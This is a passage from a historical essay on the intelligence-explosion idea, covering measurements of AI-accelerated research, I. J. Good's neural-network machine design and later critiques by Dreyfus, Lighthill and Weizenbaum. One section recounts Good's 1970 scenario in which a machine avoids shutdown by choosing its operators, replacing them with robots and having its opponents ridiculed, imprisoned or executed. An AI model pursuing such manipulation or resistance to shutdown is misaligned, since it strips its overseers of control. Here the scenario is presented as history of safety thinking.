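If the first two are right, the product exceeds 1 when an extra point adds more than about 15 per cent to research productivity. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an extra point has added about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs largely by themselves. That makes the product about 0.6, so an extra 1 per cent of research effort eventually yields another 0.6 per cent through better AI, then about 0.35 per cent, and so on. Chalmers's critics would expect this shrinking series, though the 9 per cent figure seems to have been rising lately.

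The authors call the calculation very rough, and modest changes to it can reverse the result. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but also cite an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate in their formula would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent. But they also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders rose 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is therefore growing faster than they assumed, the threshold should be higher. In a note for METR (2026), the research group where Cunningham works, he and one of his co-authors wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

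The 9 per cent figure is the weakest part because it rests on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff reported a factor of about four for one of the company's models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews part of an Anthropic risk report, notes that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also objects that Anthropic's argument leaves out the chance of a substantial acceleration before machines can do all the research. Good's argument leaves this out too, because it begins with a machine that already surpasses people at everything.

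Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is easier than finding a new one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as its model Claude writes it, which is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad expects. *Lossy self-improvement*, in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to linear, with more repetition and waste as companies put more AI agents on a problem.

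The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. This is weak evidence, since the growth of the world's population showed no flattening in 1960 either. Anthropic believes it is on a path where efficiency keeps improving while people still choose the direction, and treats full recursive self-improvement as a separate scenario. All these measurements describe people and machines working together. They show that the feedback Good predicted exists, but not yet that it is strong enough to sustain itself.

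### From survival to extinction

Good considered control further in a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes at length. He doubted that people could stop an ultraintelligent machine simply by switching off its power, as Turing had proposed in 1951. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprison or execute them later.

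At each step before the violence, people would be following advice that seemed reasonable, so they might not notice that they were losing control. Good concluded that people should watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. The story's weakest point is that he did not explain why the machine would want to stay switched on. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and called for an association to consider them. He thought even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine justified this, because the consequences would be so large.

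In the same paper he imagined a world in which machines had taken over and people had died out. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, their society might be complex and interesting but would be pointless, because nobody would be there to be interested. He gave this "zombie world" a value of zero. He thought the many human societies in which a few people had lived in luxury and most in misery had negative value, so he preferred the zombie world to them.

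By 1982 Good was asking how to make a machine ethical. Philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and he did not want to rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. This approach has the same difficulty as the proviso about docility. People would have to trust the machine's answers before they knew whether it was ethical, and they might not recognize a wrong answer from a machine much cleverer than they are.

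In 1998, when Good was in his eighties, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a short biography, which he wrote in the third person. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and prints an extract. In it, Good quotes the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that "we are lemmings" and that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

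Barrat calls this a U-turn and says that he had always grouped Good with the optimists. Good did change his mind, but less than that suggests. He had mentioned the extermination of the human race in 1959 and the uncertain sign in 1965, so he had long taken the bad outcome seriously, and in 1998 he only suspected that it was more likely. He does not withdraw the argument for an explosion in the extract, but he had lost his confidence in politics. In 1962 he had wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and had predicted that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

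## The machine Good proposed to build

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up very little of his paper, which is about fifty pages long. Most of the rest is about how a brain, or a machine resembling one, could hold memories and meanings. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network, and that its designers would need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both. He offered a theory but no detailed design, and wrote that the machine would not be on the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have ...".

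### Hebb's cell assemblies

Good started from a theory that the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949. The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, act on one another through junctions called synapses, and a neuron fires when the excitation reaching it exceeds the inhibition by a large enough margin. *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* quotes Hebb's proposal that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, some growth or chemical change makes it better at doing so. Neurons that are often active together therefore become strongly connected, forming a group that Hebb called a cell assembly.

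The connections in an assembly form closed loops, so activity can go round them for a while after the stimulus ends. According to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, this lets assemblies serve as a basis for thought, since a person can keep thinking of a triangle after looking away from it. The theory also explains how people recognize triangles. *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* points out that triangles of different shapes and sizes stimulate different points on the retina and different neurons in the brain. If they all end up activating the same assembly, the person sees a triangle every time. A train of thought is then a series of assemblies that become active one after another.

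Hebb's student Peter Milner noticed a fault in this. If neurons could only excite one another, activity would spread until a single assembly filled the whole cortex, the brain's outer layer. Milner therefore assumed that neurons also inhibit their neighbours. Good added a central control, deeper in the brain, which would send out more inhibition as the cortex became more active.

### How one thought calls up another

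In Good's version, an assembly often represents a word or a familiar phrase. It dominates the cortex for about half a second, then tires and breaks up. Some smaller, more densely connected groups inside it, which Good called subassemblies, stay active longer, typically for about ten seconds. A ten-second sentence would involve about twenty assemblies, and many of their subassemblies would still be active at the end. He suggested that assemblies correspond to conscious thoughts and subassemblies to thoughts just outside consciousness.

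Two assemblies are associated if they have subassemblies in common. When assemblies B and C have just been active, they pull on a third assembly, A, with a strength that Good wrote as

|A·B| + |A·C| − |A·B·C|

Here |A·B| is the total strength of the active subassemblies that A shares with B, and |A·C| is the same for A and C. The last term subtracts the strength of the subassemblies common to all three, which would otherwise count twice. Suppose someone has just thought of "ferry" and "money". If the assembly for "fare" shares six equally strong subassemblies with "ferry" and five with "money", including two common to all three, the pull on it is 6 + 5 − 2 = 9. If "river" shares eight with "ferry" and none with "money", the pull on it is 8. The central control also contributes, but if it contributes equally to both, "fare" comes to mind.

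This would explain why it helps to think of related facts when trying to remember a name, since each fact leaves behind subassemblies that may belong to the name. It would also explain why a wrong name brings up clues of its own that can block the right name for several seconds.

Good also applied the theory to the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If Aitken had one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, the digit he had just recited could not determine the next one, because the same digit is followed by different digits in different places. But Good assumed that the subassemblies of each digit die out one by one, so a 4 recited six digits ago leaves a different trace from a 4 recited just now. The active subassemblies would then record the last six digits in order. If no string of six digits occurs twice in the part Aitken had memorized, the last six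 determine the next one, so 415926 would lead him to 5.

The theory is weaker on grammar, which Good set aside for simplicity. His formula gives the same answer if B and C change places, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Fading traces could record word order, but "dog bites man" and "man bitten by dog" mean the same thing with the nouns in opposite order. Later versions of Hebb's theory did not solve this problem. *Neurally Implementable Semantic Networks* (2013) found no complete proposal for how assemblies could represent relations, such as those among a mother, a father and a child.

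### Why the machine had to be ultraparallel

Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons. They all work at the same time, while a conventional computer of his time did one thing after another. Good expected electronic parts to be a million times faster than neurons, but a computer that updated five billion simulated neurons in turn would still take 5,000 times as long as the cortex. Since each neuron has thousands of synapses, the real gap would be larger. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once.

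The difficulty was finding information, since storing it was already easy. Good wrote that a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a machine of the 1960s could hold that many. He argued from statistics of word use that the effort of finding a word in memory grows only with the logarithm of its frequency rank. By this rule, the 10,000th most common word takes four times as much effort to find as the tenth. If the brain checked words one at a time, starting with the most common, finding the 10,000th would take a thousand times as much effort as finding the tenth.

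Good admitted that the case was uncertain. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may do far more operations than a machine with reliable parts would need.

Working in parallel is also wasteful if most parts are idle, as they would be if each concept had its own neuron. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) compared a better arrangement to the punched cards that libraries used as an index. If a card has 1,000 positions and each index term has its own random set of 34, a document with twenty terms will have holes in about half the positions, which allows the greatest variety of cards. One hole can serve several terms, but a term's whole pattern is still recognizable.

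By the same reasoning, each neuron could belong to many assemblies. Good chose twenty terms because Twenty Questions is a reasonably fair game, and concluded that each assembly would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex, a figure he called "not much better than a guess". A thirtieth is about 170 million neurons, and two unrelated assemblies would share between five and six million of them by chance.

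### Radio links, an ordinary computer and a body

So many neurons would need an enormous number of connections. Even a simple network with one neuron for each of 30,000 words would need about 900 million fibres to link every word to every other in both directions. Good suggested connecting the neurons by radio instead. Many of the artificial neurons would contain a tiny transmitter and receiver, with a range much shorter than the machine's length. Two neighbouring neurons would be connected if one transmitted on or near a frequency that the other could receive. More accurate tuning would strengthen the connection, so the machine could learn by adjusting its tuning.

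Good did not know which features of the brain mattered, but he suspected that the thinness of the cortex was one of them. If mathematics could not settle the question, he wanted to experiment with small networks and then with one of five billion neurons, as many as in the cortex, arranged 50 thick, 10,000 long and 10,000 wide.

The network could also use a conventional computer. In 1959 Good had proposed giving the computer the parts of thinking that people had analysed completely, and leaving the rest to partly random networks. He thought this division roughly matched the one between the conscious and unconscious mind. By 1965 he had added a large, slow information store and a film of everything the machine experienced, with the time of each event. He wrote that this would make perfect recall possible.

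The machine might also have artificial limbs and senses of sight and touch, because a human would find it easier to teach a machine that acted in the physical world. As with Turing's child machine, the teaching would rely partly on reward and punishment.

### Learning by chance

Good's learning rule gives each artificial synapse a limited number of possible strengths. A synapse that helps to fire or inhibit a neuron has a small probability of moving up one step in strength, and one that goes unused for a certain time has a small probability of moving down one step.

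Small probabilities are necessary because each assembly is so large. If every synapse in an assembly became stronger at each use, frequently used synapses would soon reach their maximum strength, and the machine could no longer distinguish important connections from unimportant ones. But if each synapse has a one in a thousand chance of changing, a single use of an assembly of 170 million neurons changes at least 170,000 synapses, assuming each neuron contributes at least one. The machine could therefore learn something from one experience without overwriting what it already knew.

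The downward steps make unused memories fade. Even frequently recalled memories lose their weaker subassemblies, and Good thought this was why old memories become simpler and more stereotyped. He also suggested that sleep gives half-formed subassemblies time to organize themselves without interference from active assemblies. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might also need to rest, "but not by being switched off".

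### The economy of meaning

People usually remember the meaning of a text but forget its wording. Good explained this by comparing understanding to the way a communication system reshapes distorted pulses before passing them on. A listener replaces a particular sound with a word, and a series of words with a meaning. Each replacement discards detail, which leaves less to store and process.

To show how much this could save, Good supposed that people can express each proposition in 100 ways. "The shop is shut" and "the store has closed" would be two wordings of one proposition. A brain that stored meanings instead of wordings would need one entry for each proposition rather than 100.

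Storing meanings saves even more on associations. If "the shop is shut" reminds someone that there is no milk, and each proposition has 100 wordings, connecting every pair of wordings would take 100 × 100 = 10,000 links. Connecting the two meanings takes one. For a million such associations, a brain would need a million links instead of ten billion.

Good called the figure of 100 a pure guess, but whatever the figure, the saving on links is the square of the saving on propositions. He left out the work of getting from each wording to its meaning. This work is probably modest by comparison, because the same knowledge of grammar and synonyms applies to a great many propositions.

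One way to store meanings would be to invent a language with exactly one standard form for each proposition. Good thought this would be extremely difficult and might even require an ultraintelligent machine. He preferred to let the network learn meanings from experience, as a child does.

### A formula for meaning

Good identified the meaning of a statement, for a particular person or machine, with its effect on what they think next. His formula, with one letter changed for clarity, is

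log [ P(A | R·G·S) / P(A | R·G·not-S) ]

- P(… | …) is the probability of whatever stands before the bar, given everything after it.
- A is an assembly that might become active next.
- R is the sequence of assemblies that has just been active.
- G is the subject's psychological "set", or what he is currently prepared to notice and do.
- S means that the subject has been told the statement and has no reason to doubt it.
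- Not-S means that he has been told the statement is false.

Suppose S is "the ice is thin", the subject has been thinking about skating, and A is his assembly for danger. If the probability of A is 0.4 when he hears that the ice is thin and 0.1 when he hears that it isn't, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm to base 2 is 2. For the denial of the statement, the value is −2. The meaning of the statement is the set of such values for every A, R and G.

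Statisticians call this kind of logarithm a weight of evidence. An observer who saw A become active could use it to judge whether the subject had heard the statement or its denial. Good also considered comparing S with having been told nothing, but he rejected this as a measure of meaning because the result depends on what the subject already believed. A skater already sure that the ice was thin would learn nothing from the warning, but would still understand it.

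An obvious difficulty with the formula is that a statement can affect thoughts in ways unrelated to its meaning. The word "ice", for example, might remind one skater of a childhood holiday. Good suggested finding the literal meaning by using only "literal-minded" people and robots, but an experimenter would already have to know the literal meaning to choose them.

### Comparison with present neural networks

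Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble Good's machine most closely in their use of language. He wanted his machine to handle ordinary language easily so that its instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it. It would also translate, and perhaps write fine prose and poetry at high speed. Language models do all of these things, with varying success. They calculate a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. A researcher can therefore calculate something close to Good's formula by adding a statement or its denial to the text, although the resulting probabilities are for the model's next words, not its thoughts.

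Language models also learn meanings from use, as Good had hoped. He observed that people who have never connected "ferry" with "fare" can still see that the two go together, as "bus" and "fare" do. He attributed this to the other words that "ferry" and "bus" have in common. He also suggested representing index terms and documents by lists of numbers, calculated from how often each term occurs in each document, and comparing the lists to judge relevance. He thought the calculation would be very large. Language models also represent words by lists of numbers, which they learn from vast amounts of text.

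Good expected language to come late. He thought most of the struggle would be building a machine with the intelligence of an ape, which would know the physical world before it learned to talk about it. Language models instead learned mainly from text, without limbs or a sense of touch.

Present coding agents have a close counterpart to the attached computer, since their neural networks hand work over to ordinary programs. The radio links have no close counterpart, because artificial neurons are now mostly numbers in the memory of digital chips and need no physical links to one another, while cables connect the chips. The chips work in parallel on a huge scale, as Good expected.

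The usual way to train a neural network differs from Good's learning rule. It calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the network's errors, and adjusts all the connections accordingly. Good thought connections would change too fast if the changes did not depend on chance, unless only a tiny part of the machine was active, but he was assuming that a connection had only a few possible strengths. A connection with very many possible strengths can move a thousandth of a step every time, which on average has the same effect as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a full step.

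Hebb's and Good's theories also had little influence on the design of present networks. Artificial neurons began as simplified versions of real ones, but Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017. It has no assemblies that tire after half a second and no central control modelled on the brain.

Good had allowed that a detailed theory might be unnecessary. He thought builders could make up for a lack of ingenuity with money and size, so that a carelessly designed machine of ten trillion components might be as good as a well-designed one of a billion. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that its language model Kimi K2 had a trillion adjustable connection strengths, which falls within this range if each one counts as a component. Kimi K2 shows that engineers could build a network of roughly the size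 Good had in mind, and teach it to use language, without first working out how the brain does it. It does not confirm his estimate, because it is not ultraintelligent.

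## Dreyfus, Lighthill and Weizenbaum against the aim

I. J. Good thought that builders with enough money might not need a complete theory of the mind. In the same year, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued that no amount of money would help, because digital computers were the wrong kind of machine. In the 1970s, James Lighthill doubted that artificial intelligence was a single field with an aim of its own, and Joseph Weizenbaum thought that researchers should not pursue parts of the aim even if they could achieve them.

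### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation. RAND hired Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate the AI research led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and he concluded that the research was on completely the wrong track.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) examined programs for playing games, solving problems, translating languages and recognizing patterns. He thought work in these areas tended to begin with an impressive success and then stall. The plainest case was translation, where researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on the subject, but there was still no program that could reliably use context to choose the right word.

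Dreyfus believed that people avoid such difficulties through three abilities that programs lacked, one of which he called fringe consciousness. A chess player whose comments Simon had recorded began by noticing that a rook was undefended, before working out any moves. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that a player considers fewer than 100 positions before moving, so this player could hardly have found the rook by checking every possibility. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, which the player was barely aware of, had drawn his attention to the rook.

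Another ability was telling what is essential to a problem from what is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems by ignoring unimportant steps. But the programmers had decided which steps were unimportant, sorting twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential. A program that did the sorting itself would need a standard of importance, and if a further program had to supply that standard, it would need one too. Dreyfus concluded that this series of programs would never end unless a person stepped in.

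The third ability was tolerating ambiguity. In "she waited by the bank with her fishing rod", the word "rod" shows which kind of bank is meant, but "rod" also has several meanings, and "fishing" helps to show which one applies. A reader can leave each word's meaning slightly vague until the other words make it clear enough. Dreyfus thought that a computer had to fix each word's meaning exactly before using it to interpret the others, and so would reason in a circle.

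Based on these abilities, Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers could manage rote tasks, such as learning nonsense syllables, and simple formal ones, such as tic-tac-toe and checkers. They would make only limited progress with complex formal tasks like chess, and none with the informal activities of daily life, including ordinary language. AI researchers saw a continuum, with their programs at the low end and human intelligence further along. In their anthology of AI papers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon.

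The remark exposes a gap in the optimists' reasoning, since a method's early successes don't show how far it can go. But they don't show that its progress will stop either, so Dreyfus's case depends on whether computers could acquire the three abilities or do without them. He admitted that he could not say in advance how closely clever rules might approximate human results.

### Papert's reply and a game of chess

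The mathematician Seymour Papert, a colleague of Marvin Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long and angry draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong, and told a story about chess.

Dreyfus had written in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and had twice told how a ten-year-old beat one in 1960. While a second article of his was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him soundly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as the only comment. He protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction.

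Dreyfus was right about the sentence, but he had also written that computers were near the limit of what they could do and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". The game is evidence against a nearby limit, because a program that appeared within about two years of his paper had already passed the level he described. It is weak evidence about anything larger, because one amateur lost a single game with exact rules. The result had no bearing on translation or everyday problems, where Dreyfus expected computers to fail completely.

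Papert had better arguments against Dreyfus than the game. Dreyfus had imagined a machine that bets on horses by considering a limited list of facts, such as each horse's age, jockey and past performance. It would sometimes lose because it left out a decisive fact, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod. Papert pointed out that human bettors miss such things too. The example shows at most that no machine is infallible, but Dreyfus used it to argue that no machine could equal an ordinary person. A machine could lose some races and still bet better than any person.

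Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored numbers. Dreyfus had written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead. With only five choices at each move, there are about 95 trillion sequences of that length, and examining them at a million a second would take three years. More seriously, Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking whether one with a million times their capacity might do better. Papert expected an intelligent machine to need a great deal of knowledge, which a single programmer with limited access to a computer could not supply. He therefore thought that shortages of money and talented people explained the field's limitations better than any barrier in principle.

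Later readers have judged Dreyfus more favorably. After reading the 1965 paper, Muehlhauser found it largely correct about the AI of its day, "for roughly the right reasons", though he had expected Dreyfus to be badly misinformed. He thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed by the methods of the time, with explicit rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described this approach as one of two schools in AI, the other of which simulated neurons and took learning as its model of intelligence.

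Muehlhauser's reading makes Dreyfus's argument stronger, but it does not fit everything Dreyfus wrote. In a footnote to his four areas, Dreyfus said that machines able to perform informal activities "could not be digital computers". He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but he thought the calculation would take far too long. He does not seem to have considered that a digital computer might run something less detailed than a brain and still learn to recognize patterns without explicit rules.

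### Lighthill's three categories

Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more requests to fund AI and wanted an outsider's opinion, so it asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on the motion of fluids. He spent two months reading and consulting people in and around the field, including Good, and finished his survey in July 1972. The Council published it with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

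Lighthill sorted the research by its purpose into three categories:

- Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people for specific purposes, such as reading print, guiding missiles or proving theorems.
- Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, for example building a model of part of the brain to test a theory of how it works.
- Category B stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". A robot in this sense imitates some human abilities without doing a useful job, and is supposed to teach researchers something that helps with A or C.

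Lighthill thought that automation and brain research each had clear aims but were largely unrelated. He placed automation with engineering, and brain research with biology and psychology. The case for treating AI as one field therefore depended on category B, where he found progress most disappointing and good reasons for the work hardest to identify.

Lighthill's scheme left no good place for a machine with general intelligence. Such a machine would not serve one specific purpose and need not resemble a brain, so it would have to be classed with the robots. Lighthill suspected that people built robots partly because the idea of them had fascinated the public since the Middle Ages, and he asked whether scientists had a duty to "minister to the public's general penchant for robots". He was willing to support machines that exceeded people at particular jobs, but he doubted that anyone had a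 scientific reason to build one that could do everything.

Lighthill put much of the blame for past disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a program plans a delivery round by trying every order of the stops, at a million orders a second. With ten stops there are 3,628,800 orders, which take under four seconds. With fifteen stops the program needs about fifteen days, and with twenty it needs 77,000 years. An impressive demonstration with ten stops would therefore show almost nothing about how the program would handle a real delivery round. Much faster methods exist for this problem, but people need to know enough about it to find them. He was disappointed that programs worked well only when people had put in such detailed knowledge.

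### "Look ma, no hands"

In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that the three categories omitted AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving in their own right, whether a person, an animal or a machine does the solving. Chess, for instance, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If the problem determines the method to this extent, problem solving can be studied separately from both engineering and biology.

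McCarthy used chess as an example of what experiments could reveal. Programs usually made mistakes because they had never examined the right line of play, so deciding what to examine mattered more than scoring positions. Lighthill, like the first chess programmers, had assumed that a program's skill lay mainly in the scoring. McCarthy added that AI researchers had worked from the beginning on heuristics to reduce the combinatorial explosion, so the problem was not news to them. Lighthill had also praised conventional engineers for landing aeroplanes automatically. McCarthy replied that they relied on radio signals and a straight, empty runway, and that a machine would need AI to find and land on a dirt strip with cows on it.

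This is a good answer to the charge that AI had no aim of its own, but it doesn't show that the field was close to achieving the aim. McCarthy admitted that progress had been only moderate. He said that much AI work suffered from the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the result without explaining how the program works. He also criticized colleagues who had invented a general scheme of intelligence and then published dates by which computers would reach certain levels. He had made a dated prediction himself, betting £250 that chess programs would be much better by 1978, and he lost the bet.

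McCarthy also criticized the theory behind Good's machine. He thought it implausible that Hebb's cell assemblies would learn much without some additional organization, and said that filling the gaps in Hebb's ideas would take something much larger than the original work.

Donald Michie of Edinburgh wrote one of the replies in the Council's volume and joined McCarthy in a televised debate with Lighthill in June 1973. Like McCarthy, he saw the subject as a search for a theory of intelligence that would cover both animals and machines. By 1973 his group's robot, Freddy, could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and put them together. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lighthill report*, Lighthill had found attempts to combine eye, hand and common sense in one robot entirely disappointing. Freddy was an advance on those attempts, though moving from a toy car to factory work would make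 the problem disproportionately harder.

According to the overview in the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues, the survey caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the Council, and this lasted almost a decade. According to one history quoted by Muehlhauser, the government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Research continued on a smaller scale until the 1980s, when the Alvey programme brought new money. Lighthill had not recommended such broad cuts, since he supported categories A and C.

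### Weizenbaum's question

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not they can. He saw no way to put an upper limit on the intelligence a machine might in principle reach.

ELIZA, a program Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, had alarmed him. It imitated a psychotherapist by applying simple rules to whatever the user typed. If someone typed that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. It understood nothing, but people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists suggested that similar programs could treat hundreds of patients an hour.

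Weizenbaum thought it wrong to replace a person with a machine in any role that requires respect, understanding or love, such as therapist or judge. He argued that human understanding comes from having a body, growing up in a family and knowing that one will die. A computer has a different history, so even a very intelligent one would remain alien to human concerns and should not decide matters that depend on them. He also opposed projects, such as speech recognition, that could have irreversible side effects and met no pressing need. He feared that speech recognition would make it cheap for governments to monitor telephone calls.

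In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He thought that vehement and vague moralizing would invite abuse by people in authority. Weizenbaum reported that McCarthy had asked him in debate what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer.

The question is a fair reply to anyone who thinks judges have knowledge that a machine could never acquire. But it does not answer Weizenbaum's objection to replacing them, because a defendant may want to be judged by someone who could be in her place, however much the computer knows. McCarthy's complaint about vagueness is stronger, because respect and understanding matter to some degree in teaching, nursing and selling shoes, and Weizenbaum gave no clear rule for which of these jobs machines might do. It is also not obvious that a patient who cannot get a human therapist is better off with nobody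 than with a machine.

### Expert systems and a disputed winter

As researchers grew wary of predicting general intelligence, they also changed what they built. Muehlhauser quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson as saying that the field turned during the 1970s from general problem solvers to "expert programs", partly because building general systems was very hard. An expert system applies rules collected from specialists to one narrow job. R1, for example, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

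Such programs could exceed most people at one job, as Samuel's had at checkers, and their makers seldom claimed more. Muehlhauser examined a research project's collection of forecasts, which included only three published between 1971 and 1992 that gave a date for something like human-level AI. All three were extrapolated from the growth of computing power, not from the success of expert systems. The collection has gaps, since the searchers came from one fairly small network and may have overlooked other writers. Even so, three in more than twenty years is very few for a field whose leading figures had once made such forecasts in public speeches.

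The older researchers remembered those speeches. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that when money was scarce they had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration", and he worried that the new fashion would also end in disappointment. At a panel discussion in 1984, the moderator, Drew McDermott, described a "deep unease" among those who had been in AI for more than about four years. He urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter".

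The term thus began during a boom, as a warning about the future. Writers later applied it to the 1970s as well, and historians disagree about whether it fits. Those who say it does point to the Lighthill report and cuts at the Pentagon's research agency, known by then as DARPA. Some also mention earlier losses. The American government stopped funding machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and money for neural networks dwindled after Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that simple versions had severe limits. But Nilsson, in a history that Muehlhauser quotes, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Thomas Haigh went further in a 2023 column, "There Was No 'First AI Winter'", arguing that the AI community kept growing through the 1970s.

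The disagreement is partly about what to measure. British research and American work on translation clearly suffered. The field as a whole shrank little, if at all, but its published ambitions became more modest. A researcher in 1980 could have a bigger budget than in 1965 and still avoid saying that machines would soon think as well as people.

### The objections after fifty years

Present systems have disproved Dreyfus's broadest claim. Language models translate, and they usually choose the right sense of a word like "bank" from the words around it. Other neural networks recognize faces in poor light. Dreyfus had said that no digital computer could perform these informal activities. His narrower claim, about programs that follow explicit rules, has held up much better. Researchers made most of this progress by training networks on examples, without having to write down what makes a painting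 look like a Cézanne. He and Papert each missed something the other saw, since learned networks did well at these tasks only after computers had become far more powerful.

Dreyfus's comparison of AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon is now a much weaker argument against human-level AI, because programs do a good deal of the intellectual work that he thought gradual progress could not reach. The comparison still applies to predictions about machines far beyond the human level. Anthropic has observed that progress has not flattened so far, but this describes only progress to date, and such machines may still be out of reach.

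According to the entry on the *Lighthill report*, Lighthill expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain modelling would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work meant to connect automation with brain modelling. Instead, a single language model can now write programs, translate and help with mathematics, so the search for general methods has proved useful for automation. The combinatorial explosion remains because it follows from arithmetic, but networks can now learn which possibilities are worth examining.

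Weizenbaum never said that machines would fail, so better machines cannot refute him. But they do remove one easy reason to agree with him. In 1976 a hospital could reject a computer therapist because ELIZA did not understand patients, without deciding whether a program that gave good advice would be acceptable. Many people now take their troubles to chatbots that converse far better than ELIZA, and they often find the answers helpful, so the question has become practical.

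## The return of the idea, from Moravec to Bostrom

By the 1980s few AI researchers wrote about machines that would surpass people. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, Rosenberg (1988) considered the social effects of expert systems, image processing, robotics and programs that handle ordinary language. The older idea survived mostly in fiction and in the writings of a few scientists. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a supercomputer built for the Cold War arms race takes control of the planet. lukeprog quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in earnest that same year that the great powers would have to hand their decisions to superhuman machines or be dominated by countries that had.

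### Moravec and the speed of computers

The roboticist Hans Moravec revived the idea in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated how much computing the human brain does and extended the trend in computer power to predict when machines would match it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years.

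*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) describes a 1997 version of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec started from the retina, which detects edges as robot vision programs do, so he could see how much computing the task takes. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about a thousand for each neuron. Bostrom instead counted the signals at every synapse and got an upper limit of about 10¹⁷ operations a second.

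Moravec used the same comparison to explain why AI had disappointed people. He argued that researchers' computers had stayed at about a million instructions a second for several decades because budgets fell as fast as the price of computing. Researchers used ten-million-dollar machines in the mid-1960s and ten-thousand-dollar workstations by the late 1980s. A million instructions a second is a hundred-millionth of his figure for the brain, and he compared it to the power of an insect. If he was right, the failures that Dreyfus and Lighthill described are weak evidence about what faster machines could do.

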